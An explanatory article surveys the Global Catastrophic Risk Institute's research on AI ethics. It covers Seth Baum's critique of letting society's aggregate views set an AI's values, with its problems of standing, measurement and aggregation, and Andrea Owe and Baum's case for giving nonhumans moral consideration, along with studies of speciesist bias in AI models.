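# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's AI ethics research on social choice, nonhumans and sustainability

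## The institute, the three papers and the case for letting society decide

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan American think tank that studies events that could badly damage or destroy human civilization, such as nuclear war and runaway AI. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. Baum, its executive director, recounts in *Bio* that he studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before earning a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. Andrea Owe, a research associate at the institute when she and Baum wrote together, is an environmental moral philosopher, according to CSER, the Cambridge research center that hosted her in the spring of 2022. Both came to AI from environmental subjects. In *Greetings*, Baum (2026) says he uses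 his background in environmental ethics to criticize prominent approaches to AI ethics.

Three of the institute's papers concern the values that developers should build into AI systems. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) asked whether designers can leave the choice of values to society, and concluded that they cannot. Baum submitted the paper in July 2016, and the journal *AI & Society* published it online in September 2017 but, as he notes on his website, did not assign it to an issue until March 2020. He therefore had in mind self-driving cars, the chatbots of 2016 and a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), rather than the large language models that came later.

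Owe and Baum wrote the other two papers. *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which went online in June 2021, argues that AI ethics should value nonhumans for their own sake. *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, which they presented at a conference in Bologna that November, argues that work on AI and sustainability should do the same and should also look to the distant future. Both connect to the 2016 paper because, if society cannot supply an AI's values unaided, somebody has to say what the AI should value, and the later papers give part of an answer.

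### Social choice and the alternative to it

Social choice is the procedure for turning the views of a group's members into a group decision. In an election, each voter marks a ballot, and a counting rule turns the ballots into one result. Markets do something similar less visibly. What people buy determines how many bicycles a country makes, for example, though rich shoppers have more influence than poor ones.

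The study of such procedures dates back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet and, in its modern form, to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 work. Baum adapts the idea into a moral position he calls social choice ethics, which holds that the right ethical framework for an AI is the one that matches society's aggregate ethical views. This is broader than social choice theory in two ways. It includes the factual question of what people's ethical views are, and it allows views that do not much resemble preferences, such as the conviction that some act is forbidden whatever good might come of it.

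Baum argues that two proposals in AI ethics have this structure, although the people who developed them did not describe them that way. One is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to say what a superintelligence should aim at, assuming someone knew how to give it an aim. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

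Extrapolating a person's volition means using a detailed model of their mind to work out what they would choose under better conditions. Yudkowsky lists four: the person knows more, thinks faster, is closer to the person they wish to be, and has grown up further in the company of others. The third condition corrects more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

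The AI would do this for all of humankind and act where the extrapolated wishes cohere. In judging coherence, Yudkowsky allowed that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer toward a particular future than to rule one out. He made these weighting rules optional before he finished the essay. He also meant CEV only as a starting procedure, whose first product might be a design for its replacement.

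The other proposal is bottom-up ethics, in which an AI learns ethics by interacting with its surroundings and with other ethical agents, roughly as children do. Baum takes it from a line of work that includes Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), which compared strategies for designing machines that act as if they were moral agents. A modest example would be a self-driving car that set its speed by the habits of the people who had driven it. Baum adds that the AI does not have to be conscious to learn from interaction in this way.

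CEV and bottom-up ethics both count as social choice because each starts from the views of many individuals and ends with one view for the AI to act on. The classification is hard to dispute for CEV, even though its inputs are what people would want, not what they want now. Yudkowsky chose a collective procedure deliberately. He considered an AI that would grant each individual's own extrapolated wish but rejected it as a starting point, arguing that a collective process could later vote to become an individual one, while an individual process could not become collective. Bottom-up ethics fits less well. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines* includes artificial evolution as well as machine learning among its methods, and a designer who evolves programs toward a target she chose herself has not consulted anyone. Baum allows for this by limiting his claim to versions in which the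 AI learns to imitate people whose behavior is morally praiseworthy, though someone still has to decide who those people are.

His searches found only one earlier discussion of CEV as social choice, a brief one from 2010, and none of bottom-up ethics in those terms. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) later added value alignment, the general project of matching an AI's values to human ones, to the list of approaches that use social choice ethics. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise find that value alignment tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

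The alternative to social choice is a predetermined ethical view, which designers choose before observing society's views and the AI applies regardless of them. For example, a designer could try to program an AI to maximize the welfare of all sentient beings, as some utilitarians would, or to maximize the fitness of ecosystems. If most people cared nothing for the suffering of fish, the utilitarian AI would still count it (supposing that fish are sentient), whereas an AI that acted on those people's aggregate views would not. Baum gives these examples to show that such views are available, without defending either.

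### Three reasons to let society decide

Why would anyone prefer social choice? Baum finds three justifications, and they do not sit comfortably together.

The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum compares this to the American colonists' slogan against taxation without representation. On this view, it would be unfair for a small group of programmers to impose their own ethics on everyone else, however good those ethics were. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." He also worried that programmers who wrote down a short list of great moral principles would get some of them wrong and leave humanity no way to correct them. People once thought slavery was normal, and he supposed that some present practice would look as bad to later generations.

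The second justification is abstention. Some designers would rather not wrestle with ethics, so they leave it to society. Baum includes two different attitudes here. One is lack of interest, for which he cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that the AI field had shown little concern for its social impacts. The other is closer to humility, and belongs to designers who have thought about ethics a good deal and come away discouraged. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued in 2012 that every moral theory humans have so far devised faces serious objections, and that a superintelligence might do better at finding one. Baum gives both attitudes the same reply, and his verdict on abstention, like his verdict on the procedural justification, depends on decisions about whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them.

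The third justification is the wisdom of crowds. Many people together know things that none of them knows alone, which is one reason a market democracy might outperform a communist dictatorship, or an open scientific community might outperform scientists working alone. By the same reasoning, an AI that combined many people's ethical views might smooth out the faults in each. But Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences," in which case combining people's views might make the AI worse.

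Baum's argument against this third justification doesn't depend on any facts about crowds. A designer might claim that an AI acting on the ethical views of ten million people will behave better than one acting on hers alone. "Better" requires a measure. If the measure is the aggregate view of the ten million, her claim is true by definition and gives no reason to prefer crowds, since the AI would score perfectly whatever the crowd favored. A dictator's AI would also score perfectly by the dictator's measure. So the measure has to come from elsewhere, such as the view that less suffering among sentient beings is better. Her claim then becomes a prediction that consulting crowds leads to less suffering, which could be false. But she has now adopted a predetermined ethical view without consulting the crowd, and consults it only as a means to that end. People who appeal to fair procedure wanted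 to avoid predetermined views. Baum takes no position on whether the prediction is true, but even if it is, the designer still has to say which predetermined view she is using.

This seems right, but it is less decisive against someone who believes that ethical questions have correct answers but doesn't know them, because a crowd can help find them. Condorcet gave the classic result in 1785. If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand. But if each person has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd does even worse. Bostrom in effect worries that humanity is in this second case on some moral questions. Finding out which case holds would require an independent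 way to recognize right answers, so Baum's demand for a prior standard still applies.

Yudkowsky noticed a similar circularity in his own proposal. In his mock example, nobody can settle what "flongy" means by asking what definition they would choose if they were flongier. To avoid this, he proposed starting with conditions that don't presuppose a definition of wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster, then asking the improved person what wisdom is and repeating the process from there. This starting point assumes much less than utilitarianism does, but programmers still select it in advance. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

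### What a predetermined view might value

Predetermined views differ partly over what has value for its own sake. Philosophers call this intrinsic value, and contrast it with instrumental value, which a thing has because it promotes something else of value. In Owe and Baum's example, sunlight can produce electricity, which can power AI systems, which can help people live enjoyable lives. If enjoyable human lives have intrinsic value, then the sunlight, electricity and AI systems have instrumental value. The institute uses "moral consideration" to mean actively valuing something for its own sake.

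An ethical view is anthropocentric if it gives intrinsic value to humans only, and ecocentric if it gives intrinsic value to ecosystems. The two views often agree. Both generally favor cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, because a stable climate benefits people and ecosystems. They disagree about species whose extinction would hardly affect human welfare. An AI that plans land use might have to decide whether a quarry may destroy the only site of an obscure moss. On an anthropocentric view, the moss has almost no value, because no one eats it, studies it or would miss it. On an ecocentric view, the damage to the ecosystem counts against the quarry even if no human is worse off. Another view gives intrinsic value to the welfare of every sentient being, including animals and perhaps some future AI systems. This view isn't anthropocentric, but it gives no direct reason to save the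 moss either, because moss presumably feels nothing.

An AI that followed social choice ethics and consulted only humans could still save the moss, because some people are ecocentrists and their views would be counted along with everyone else's. Whether the moss survived would depend on how many ecocentrists there were and how much weight the designers' procedure gave them.

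## Three decisions that designers cannot hand to society

Baum's main objection to social choice ethics is that society has many aggregate views, and which one an AI finds depends on three decisions: whose ethical views to include (standing), how to identify what each of those individuals thinks (measurement), and how to combine their views into one (aggregation).

Designers cannot also leave these decisions to society, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them, and the men could have refused. Someone has to pick the first electorate, its ballots and its counting rule before that electorate can change any of them. Making the AI more intelligent does not help, because the three decisions define the question it is meant to answer.

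A defender of CEV could reply that the first electorate may hardly matter. Yudkowsky gave initial standing only to humankind, but his AI could later replace its own procedure. If people would care about animals on reflection, the AI would protect animals and might even give them standing. This may turn out to be true for cows, but their treatment would still depend on how much reflective humans care about them, and cows have no say in that.

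Baum gives the example of posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer ordinary humans. If a superintelligence manages the world according to humanity's extrapolated wishes, and humanity would prefer to stay human, posthumans will never exist. If the designers had given posthumans standing, the AI would have weighed their wish to exist against humanity's wish to stay human. It is odd to give standing to beings who may never exist, and designers could imagine any number of them. Still, two equally intelligent AIs could understand humans equally well and act differently because their designers gave standing to different groups.

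### Who has standing

The problem already arises with self-driving cars. Driving fast saves the occupants time, while driving slowly saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. Baum cites a test in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car drove itself. Designers who have a car learn its default speed from its occupants give standing to those occupants but not to others who have to live with the pollution.

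Giving standing to all of humanity would fix that, but it would include serial killers and people who might train cars to drive dangerously. Designers could exclude antisocial people, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. They would then have to define "antisocial", and Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to warn that such definitions change a great deal over time.

Children are a larger group, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may not matter much if their parents have standing, though it could bias an AI on subjects where young people think differently, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Exclusion is a greater risk for future generations, because living people tend to give them less weight. The Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so the people without standing could vastly outnumber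 those who have it.

The choice could soon matter in practice for livestock. Robots already manage animals on some farms, and factory-farm work is dangerous, unpleasant and repetitive enough to attract more automation. A robot that learned its values only from humans could continue the animals' present treatment, or worsen it if management's priorities replaced the empathy of farmhands. A robot that also learned from the animals might find ways to reduce their suffering without reducing output. It might also reduce output or, in the extreme case, decide to set the animals free. A meat company would presumably not buy such a robot, so whether animals have standing may depend on the robots' buyers as well as their designers.

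Standing could also extend to AIs themselves. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who would grant legal standing to an AI that had complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would rather that nobody build machines that deserve standing. Such machines could easily be copied, and if there were eight billion humans and nine billion copies of one AI, a rule of one vote per individual would give the copies a majority. Baum compares excluding them on those grounds to apartheid, under which a white minority disenfranchised a black majority. The comparison seems too generous to the copies because, unlike black South Africans, they could be created in order to win a vote, by someone who chose which views to multiply. But giving all the copies a single vote would also be hard to defend once they had had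 different experiences and come to disagree.

### How to find out what they think

Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but thinks people should drive efficiently. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either could plausibly capture her true view. The designer could pick the method with the better result, much as a state makes organ donation the default, but would first have to decide whether saving time is worth the pollution, which is a decision that social choice was supposed to spare designers.

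According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people answering questionnaires often endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may agree more readily with "AI should be honest" than with "AI should not deceive users", or the reverse, though the two mean nearly the same thing.

Baum cites a 2002 review of 41 studies of time preference, which is how much people value present gains and losses relative to future ones. The studies inferred discount rates from people's behavior or survey answers. At a yearly discount rate *r*, an effect *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* times as much as the same effect now. At 5%, a harm 50 years away counts about one-eleventh as much as a present harm. The rates in the studies ran from -6% to infinity. At -6%, the same harm counts about 22 times as much as a present one, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.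 An AI deciding whether to repair a waste store that would leak in 50 years could therefore treat the leak as an overwhelming concern or ignore it, depending on the rate it used.

These figures probably exaggerate people's ethical disagreement. Someone who prefers $100 now to $110 next year has expressed impatience about her own money, not a view about harm to people not yet born. Baum accepts that some of the variation comes from what researchers asked about, such as money or health, but he attributes much of it to their methods. Designers would at least have to decide which of the studies, if any, measured the attitude they need for their AI.

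CEV is meant to avoid such inconsistencies by measuring what people would think after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views, citing the philosopher David Benatar as an example. Benatar holds that it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence, but not good to benefit them by doing so. He concludes that procreation can be bad but never good, and that humanity should therefore die out after the present generation. Baum presumes that Benatar did not want this before he thought it through, in which case reflection made his view worse.

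That verdict needs a standard of "worse", as Baum insisted in discussing the wisdom of crowds, and Benatar would presumably reply that he had learned something. One philosopher's example also cannot show what reflection usually does, which Baum leaves as an open empirical question. But it does show that trusting reflection is a substantive choice. That choice leads to others, such as how long people should reflect and whether they should do so together. Yudkowsky expected people to become nicer in each other's company. Baum answers that groups are prone to groupthink, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone.

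The values of animals and future people are harder to measure. Researchers can watch a cow or scan its brain, but inferring its values from the results requires large assumptions. A rock has no brain to scan, and future people do not exist yet. Baum suggests that designers may need proxy measurement, in which an available being states the views of one that cannot be asked, as a trusted associate votes for an absent member. Somebody then has to choose the proxies. If each future person had one vote, a few proxies casting trillions of votes would outvote everyone alive, and the result would be hard to distinguish from the predetermined view of whoever appointed them.

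### How to combine the answers

Even with perfect measurements, a group can lack a coherent view. Baum gives the classic case, known as Condorcet's paradox:

| Voter | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

X and Z prefer A to B, X and Y prefer B to C, and Y and Z prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order in which an AI compares them decides the outcome. If the AI compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it will choose C. If it starts with B and C, it will choose A, and if it starts with A and C, it will choose B.

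Larger groups have the same problem. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the method resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. The same 23 rankings therefore produce a different winner under each of these three well-known rules.

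Arrow proved that better engineering can't remove the difficulty. He considered rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

One way around this is to count the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. If X and Y only slightly prefer B to C, while Z cares intensely about C, then C may be the better choice. But the AI then has to compare intensity between people, and some people hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they refuse to trade against anything. One person may think nobody should ever pollute excessively, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI might measure both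 views as infinitely strong and opposed. It could cap the strength of everyone's views, but that would misrepresent the people who hold sacred values.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from every interaction with Twitter users in 2016. This was in effect a rule for aggregating their views, though Microsoft may not have thought of it as one. People who wrote to Tay more often had more influence, so a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and suggests that one vote per person might have worked better. He does not suppose that Microsoft was trying to implement bottom-up ethics.

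Language models developed after Tay are also trained using voting rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring model to their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that in an idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and no limits on the scores, this amounts to the Borda count. A response ranks higher the more likely a random evaluator is to prefer it to a random alternative, which can favor bland answers over divisive ones. Many developers first replace each split decision with the majority's choice, and in the idealized case the rule then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Baum's argument thus applies even to designers who have never considered social choice.

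### What remains of the case for social choice

Designers can't abstain from ethics, since every option so far requires them to make an ethical decision. The procedural justification still holds in a weaker form, because Baum allows that social choice may reduce how much designers impose on everyone else, though it can't eliminate it. This reduction may matter more than he suggests. People who write a democratic constitution also choose the first electorate and the counting rule, yet they impose much less than a ruler who decides every question himself.

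Baum also argues that who counts can matter more than whether designers use social choice or a predetermined view. A car guided by social choice may drive efficiently to limit its emissions if future generations have standing, and so may a car that maximizes welfare if it includes theirs. Either car may speed if it ignores future people. Many copies of an AI could likewise dominate a vote if they can form ethical views, or a welfare calculation if they can feel pleasure and pain. The two approaches still give different results where people value something other than welfare, as many who hold sacred values do.

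In his later paper on manipulation, which appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025, Baum adds a further problem. The 2020 paper mostly took society's members and their values as given, but people can change both to get the result they want. Some manipulations change the design of the system, and others change the society to which it is applied. Baum's examples include:

| | Design | Implementation |
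|---|---|---|
| Standing | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell has no example because Baum treats any change to the counting rule as a change to the design.

He illustrates the most extreme case with two countries, one that invests in AI research and one that invests in weapons. The first builds an advanced AI that follows the aggregate values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the killers' values. Designers could guard against this by recording everyone's views on a fixed date, but they would have to think of it, and the AI would then ignore anyone born later. Milder manipulation is also possible. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By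 reporting 0, the third lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to her true rating. If the designers used the median instead, the result would be 6 whether she reported 3 or 0.

Some manipulation is good, and Baum counts the women's suffrage movement as an example because it changed who had standing for the better. Telling good manipulation from bad requires a standard that can't come entirely from society's aggregate values, since manipulation changes those values. For example, if standing goes to all living adults, killing some of them does not violate the rule, because the dead no longer have standing. Existing laws may forbid the killing, but in a dictatorship those laws might not come from social choice, and condemning the killing would require an independent ethical view.

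Baum considers a hybrid as one remedy. The AI would mainly maximize total experienced utility, roughly the happiness of all beings that can feel, and would follow social choice wherever this did not significantly reduce that total. The second country would then gain less by attacking, because the AI's main goal would not change with the electorate. However, the predetermined view would override social choice whenever much was at stake, so people who wanted a fair procedure would get it mainly for smaller matters.

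### Disagreement about what follows

Conitzer and colleagues accept many of the same difficulties but are more hopeful. They urge AI developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

Kevin Baum, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Slavkovik explicitly side with Seth Baum against them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's judgments moves the moral choices into the design of the procedure, where they are harder to see. Developers can still use social choice, in their view, but should treat it as a moral matter that needs justification and stays open to challenge.

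The two papers are closer than this suggests, since Conitzer and colleagues never claim that a voting rule is morally neutral. The papers differ mainly over standing, or whose preferences count. Conitzer and colleagues start by assuming a population of affected people whose preferences should ideally count, and mention in a footnote that others might have to represent small children and animals. Seth Baum thinks the choice of whom to include decides much of the outcome. Designers can use social choice theory to work out what a rule does once they have an electorate, but not to decide who belongs in it.

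Both papers also consider limiting how much the group decides. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and may want her phone to block nude images. They say that letting a poll of other users decide this would violate her autonomy. Conitzer and colleagues discuss building separate AIs for groups that disagree, though AIs with different goals might come into conflict.

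### What happened when companies asked the public

AI companies have begun to run small versions of such procedures. Anthropic (2023) gave standing to about 1,000 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aggregation rule required a statement to reach a threshold of consensus within these groups, which protects a smaller group better than a simple majority would. The researchers trained a model on the resulting constitution of 75 principles. They write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that developers must define the relevant public explicitly, which is Baum's point about standing.

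OpenAI's experiment drew on more countries but gave participants less control. *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four responses to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

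The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model that did the ranking. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then decided in an internal review which to adopt, postpone or reject, and did not check the final proposals with the participants.

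OpenAI has since given its own reason for not leaving values to a clever AI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make," which is close to Seth Baum's argument. Staff from across OpenAI approve the final changes to the Model Spec. Anthropic surveyed a far larger sample, 51,993 Americans, in late 2025, but did so to track public attitudes toward AI. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), companies have explored democratic control of AI values but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

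*Living constitutions* (2026) recommends that publicly mandated national AI models follow a constitution that citizens help to draft, test and revise, and argues that this would give the models a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. The state, rather than a company, would then choose the first electorate, and foreigners affected by the model might have no vote. In the experiments Anthropic and OpenAI have run so far, every participant was a living human, so animals and future people could influence the results only through participants who cared about them.

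## Why AI ethics should count nonhumans, and how far it does

In their paper on nonhumans, Owe and Baum call on the field of AI ethics to give nonhumans more moral consideration, which means valuing them for their own sake. A designer could build an AI that valued a river in this way, even though giving the river standing would change nothing because it has no ethical views for an AI to learn. Owe and Baum leave open which nonhumans deserve moral consideration (animals, ecosystems and future sentient AIs are all candidates) and which moral theory to use. People can withhold moral consideration by denying that nonhumans have intrinsic value, or by never thinking about the matter.

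*Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) places standing and moral consideration in different families of moral theory. Standing belongs to subject-based theories, such as social choice ethics, which start from the views that some population holds. Moral consideration belongs to object-based theories, which treat something as valuable whatever anyone thinks of it, as Baum's examples of predetermined views do. If a subject-based theory gives an animal standing, satisfying the animal's views has value, but the animal itself does not.

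A chicken could in principle have both standing and moral consideration. But most of its views would be hard to measure, though its dislike of a cramped cage is easy to infer. Valuing its welfare directly is therefore the more practical way to protect it.

### What Owe and Baum found in 2021

Owe and Baum searched four bodies of work for attention to nonhumans. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they mostly found none:

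| Body of work | Total | No attention to nonhumans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 | 90% |
| Projects to build artificial general intelligence | 45 | 40 | 89% |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 | 86% |
| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 | 76% |

In the two books, the only nonhumans to receive dedicated attention were AIs themselves, in discussions of their moral status.

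A document can pay attention to nonhumans without valuing them for their own sake, for example by mentioning forests only because people enjoy them. The share of work that gave nonhumans moral consideration could therefore be even smaller than the share that paid attention to them. Some chapters may have had little reason to bring nonhumans up, as an essay on patient privacy would not need to. The sets of principles are better evidence because people write them to list what matters.

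*From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, a later commentary by Baum and Owe (2023), cites the same paper for a different figure: 8 of 34 chapters address nonhumans, whereas the table implies 10 of 61. Baum and Owe do not explain the change, and neither book has 34 chapters. The conclusion holds on both counts, since nonhumans are missing from 76% of chapters on the commentary's count and 84% on the table's.

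Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues had a similar impression of the field at the time. In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), they said they knew of only five AI ethics papers that considered animals and argued for widening the field, including Owe and Baum's. More work has appeared since, including Coghlan and Parker's framework for understanding how AI could harm animals' interests.

Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, call the field's focus on humans "mainly an oversight" and report that colleagues have generally welcomed their contributions. But some of that focus is deliberate. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* reports Stuart Russell's argument that human preferences already include animals' well-being, and that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cared about animals more than humans do. Pointing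 out an oversight will not persuade someone who has considered nonhumans and decided that human concern for them is enough.

### The argument and the anthropocentric reply

Owe and Baum start from the fact that humans are animals and part of nature. What people commonly value in humans for its own sake, such as life or welfare, also occurs in other beings. They argue that it is an unfair bias to value something in a human but not the same thing in a pig. People can also have good reasons to value things that are not human traits, such as biodiversity. Anyone who restricts moral consideration to humans has to reject all of these arguments, and Owe and Baum consider that position untenable.

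The biological argument is weak by itself, since facts about ancestry do not settle what has value. The claim about bias matters more, and it is most convincing for sentient animals. If pain is bad in a person because of how it feels, and a pig's pain feels much the same, it is hard to see why species should matter. This reasoning does not apply to the river, which feels nothing. In the commentary on AI for the world and the universe, Baum and Owe cite separate arguments for valuing all living things, ecosystems and even lifeless environments. They grant that these arguments are open to debate, though they consider it beyond debate that some nonhumans have intrinsic value.

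Rather than deny that pigs suffer, an anthropocentrist can more plausibly say that morality is an arrangement among beings who can reason about right and wrong and hold one another to obligations, which pigs cannot do. Newborn babies cannot do it either, so she needs another reason to include them. She might say that babies belong to a species whose members normally develop these abilities, and that people owe a special loyalty to their own kind, as parents do to their children. This is a respectable reason to favor humans, but parents may not treat other people's children as worthless, and loyalty to humans likewise seems to justify only giving a pig's pain less weight. Owe and Baum need only show that the weight is above zero. "Untenable" is still slightly too strong, because an anthropocentrist could insist that obligations exist only between those who can return them, though she would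 then have to say that people have no obligations to babies themselves.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out another problem with basing human priority on superior mental abilities. If such abilities put humans above ants, a future AI with still greater abilities might rank above humans. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to suppose that the only threshold that matters lies just below our own species. Human-centered ethics still has defenders, including Battaglia (2026), whose *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* separates different models of anthropocentrism to arrive at a "critically human-centered" framework for AI and the environment.

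An anthropocentric AI might still protect nature because humans depend on it. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, a 2025 conference submission, includes an argument of this kind: AI should not harm humans, harming the biosphere harms humans, and so AI should not harm the biosphere. The argument is useful because it requires no agreement about intrinsic value. However, the paper counts only large-scale destruction that living systems cannot repair as harm, and treats the death of individual organisms as a normal part of natural cycles, so its argument would do little for an individual animal such as a caged hen.

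### Five recommendations

The easiest recommendation to adopt on paper would be to include nonhumans in statements of AI ethics principles. The Montréal Declaration already includes the principle that AI systems "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings." Owe and Baum give a stronger example, in which the main objective of AI is to improve "the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment," now and later.

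A company that sells tax software could easily permit sentient life to flourish, but could hardly make this its main objective. The new wording also refers to sentient "life" instead of "beings," so it might exclude a sentient AI that was not alive. And it groups animals with the natural environment, although what is good for one may be bad for the other. Moret thinks suffering may well predominate in the lives of most wild animals. If so, taking wild nature to other planets would create vast suffering, even though someone who values ecosystems for their own sake might welcome the expansion.

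Owe and Baum also want developers to consider more projects that benefit nonhumans. They point to Microsoft's AI for Earth program, which supported conservation projects such as Wild Me, where image analysis helps monitor endangered species. In their view, developers should also count the unintended harm their systems do, for example by using energy and materials, and should not use a system if the harm to nonhumans would be great enough.

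The other two recommendations are for researchers. Ethicists should study how to balance humans against nonhumans, and look for nonhuman aspects of familiar problems such as algorithmic bias. Computer scientists should find ways to build nonhuman interests into AI systems. Methods that infer values by observing human behavior may not work for other species, which is one reason Baum and Owe suggest further research on proxies.

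### Testing for bias against animals

Owe and Baum took the idea of nonhuman algorithmic bias from ecolinguistics, the study of how language represents the living world. Ecolinguists have found that English favors humans over nonhumans. For example, English speakers often use "nature" only for things that humans have not affected, as if humans were not part of nature. An AI that learns from English text could learn such habits.

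Hagendorff and colleagues looked for bias against animals in AI systems that are now old. They collected 400 photographs of hens and pigs, half in factory farms and half in free-range settings, and ran them through five image classifiers. All five did worse on the factory-farm pictures, and for four of them the difference in accuracy was between 21% and 46%. A likely reason is that popular training datasets mostly show farm animals outdoors, while most farm animals live in crowded factory farms.

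They also tested language models. When they asked GPT-3 what dogs are good for, it listed companionship, hunting, herding and protection. For pigs, it listed pork, bacon, ham and sausages. This is not very surprising, because the question invites an answer about uses and one example in the prompt said sheep are good for meat. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, gave more telling answers. It rated killing a dog as wrong and killing a pig as okay. It also rated killing a pig on the street as cruel, but accepted killing one in a slaughterhouse.

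In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 1,003 statements by imaginary speakers, such as people who love their pigskin jackets or enjoy shooting pheasants. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist (discriminated by species) and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They labeled statements about using animals for fur wrong more often (49%) than statements about using them for meat (28%), which roughly matches Western norms. Newer models did not consistently label more statements wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 30% wrong, while its successors Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled 19% and 21% wrong.

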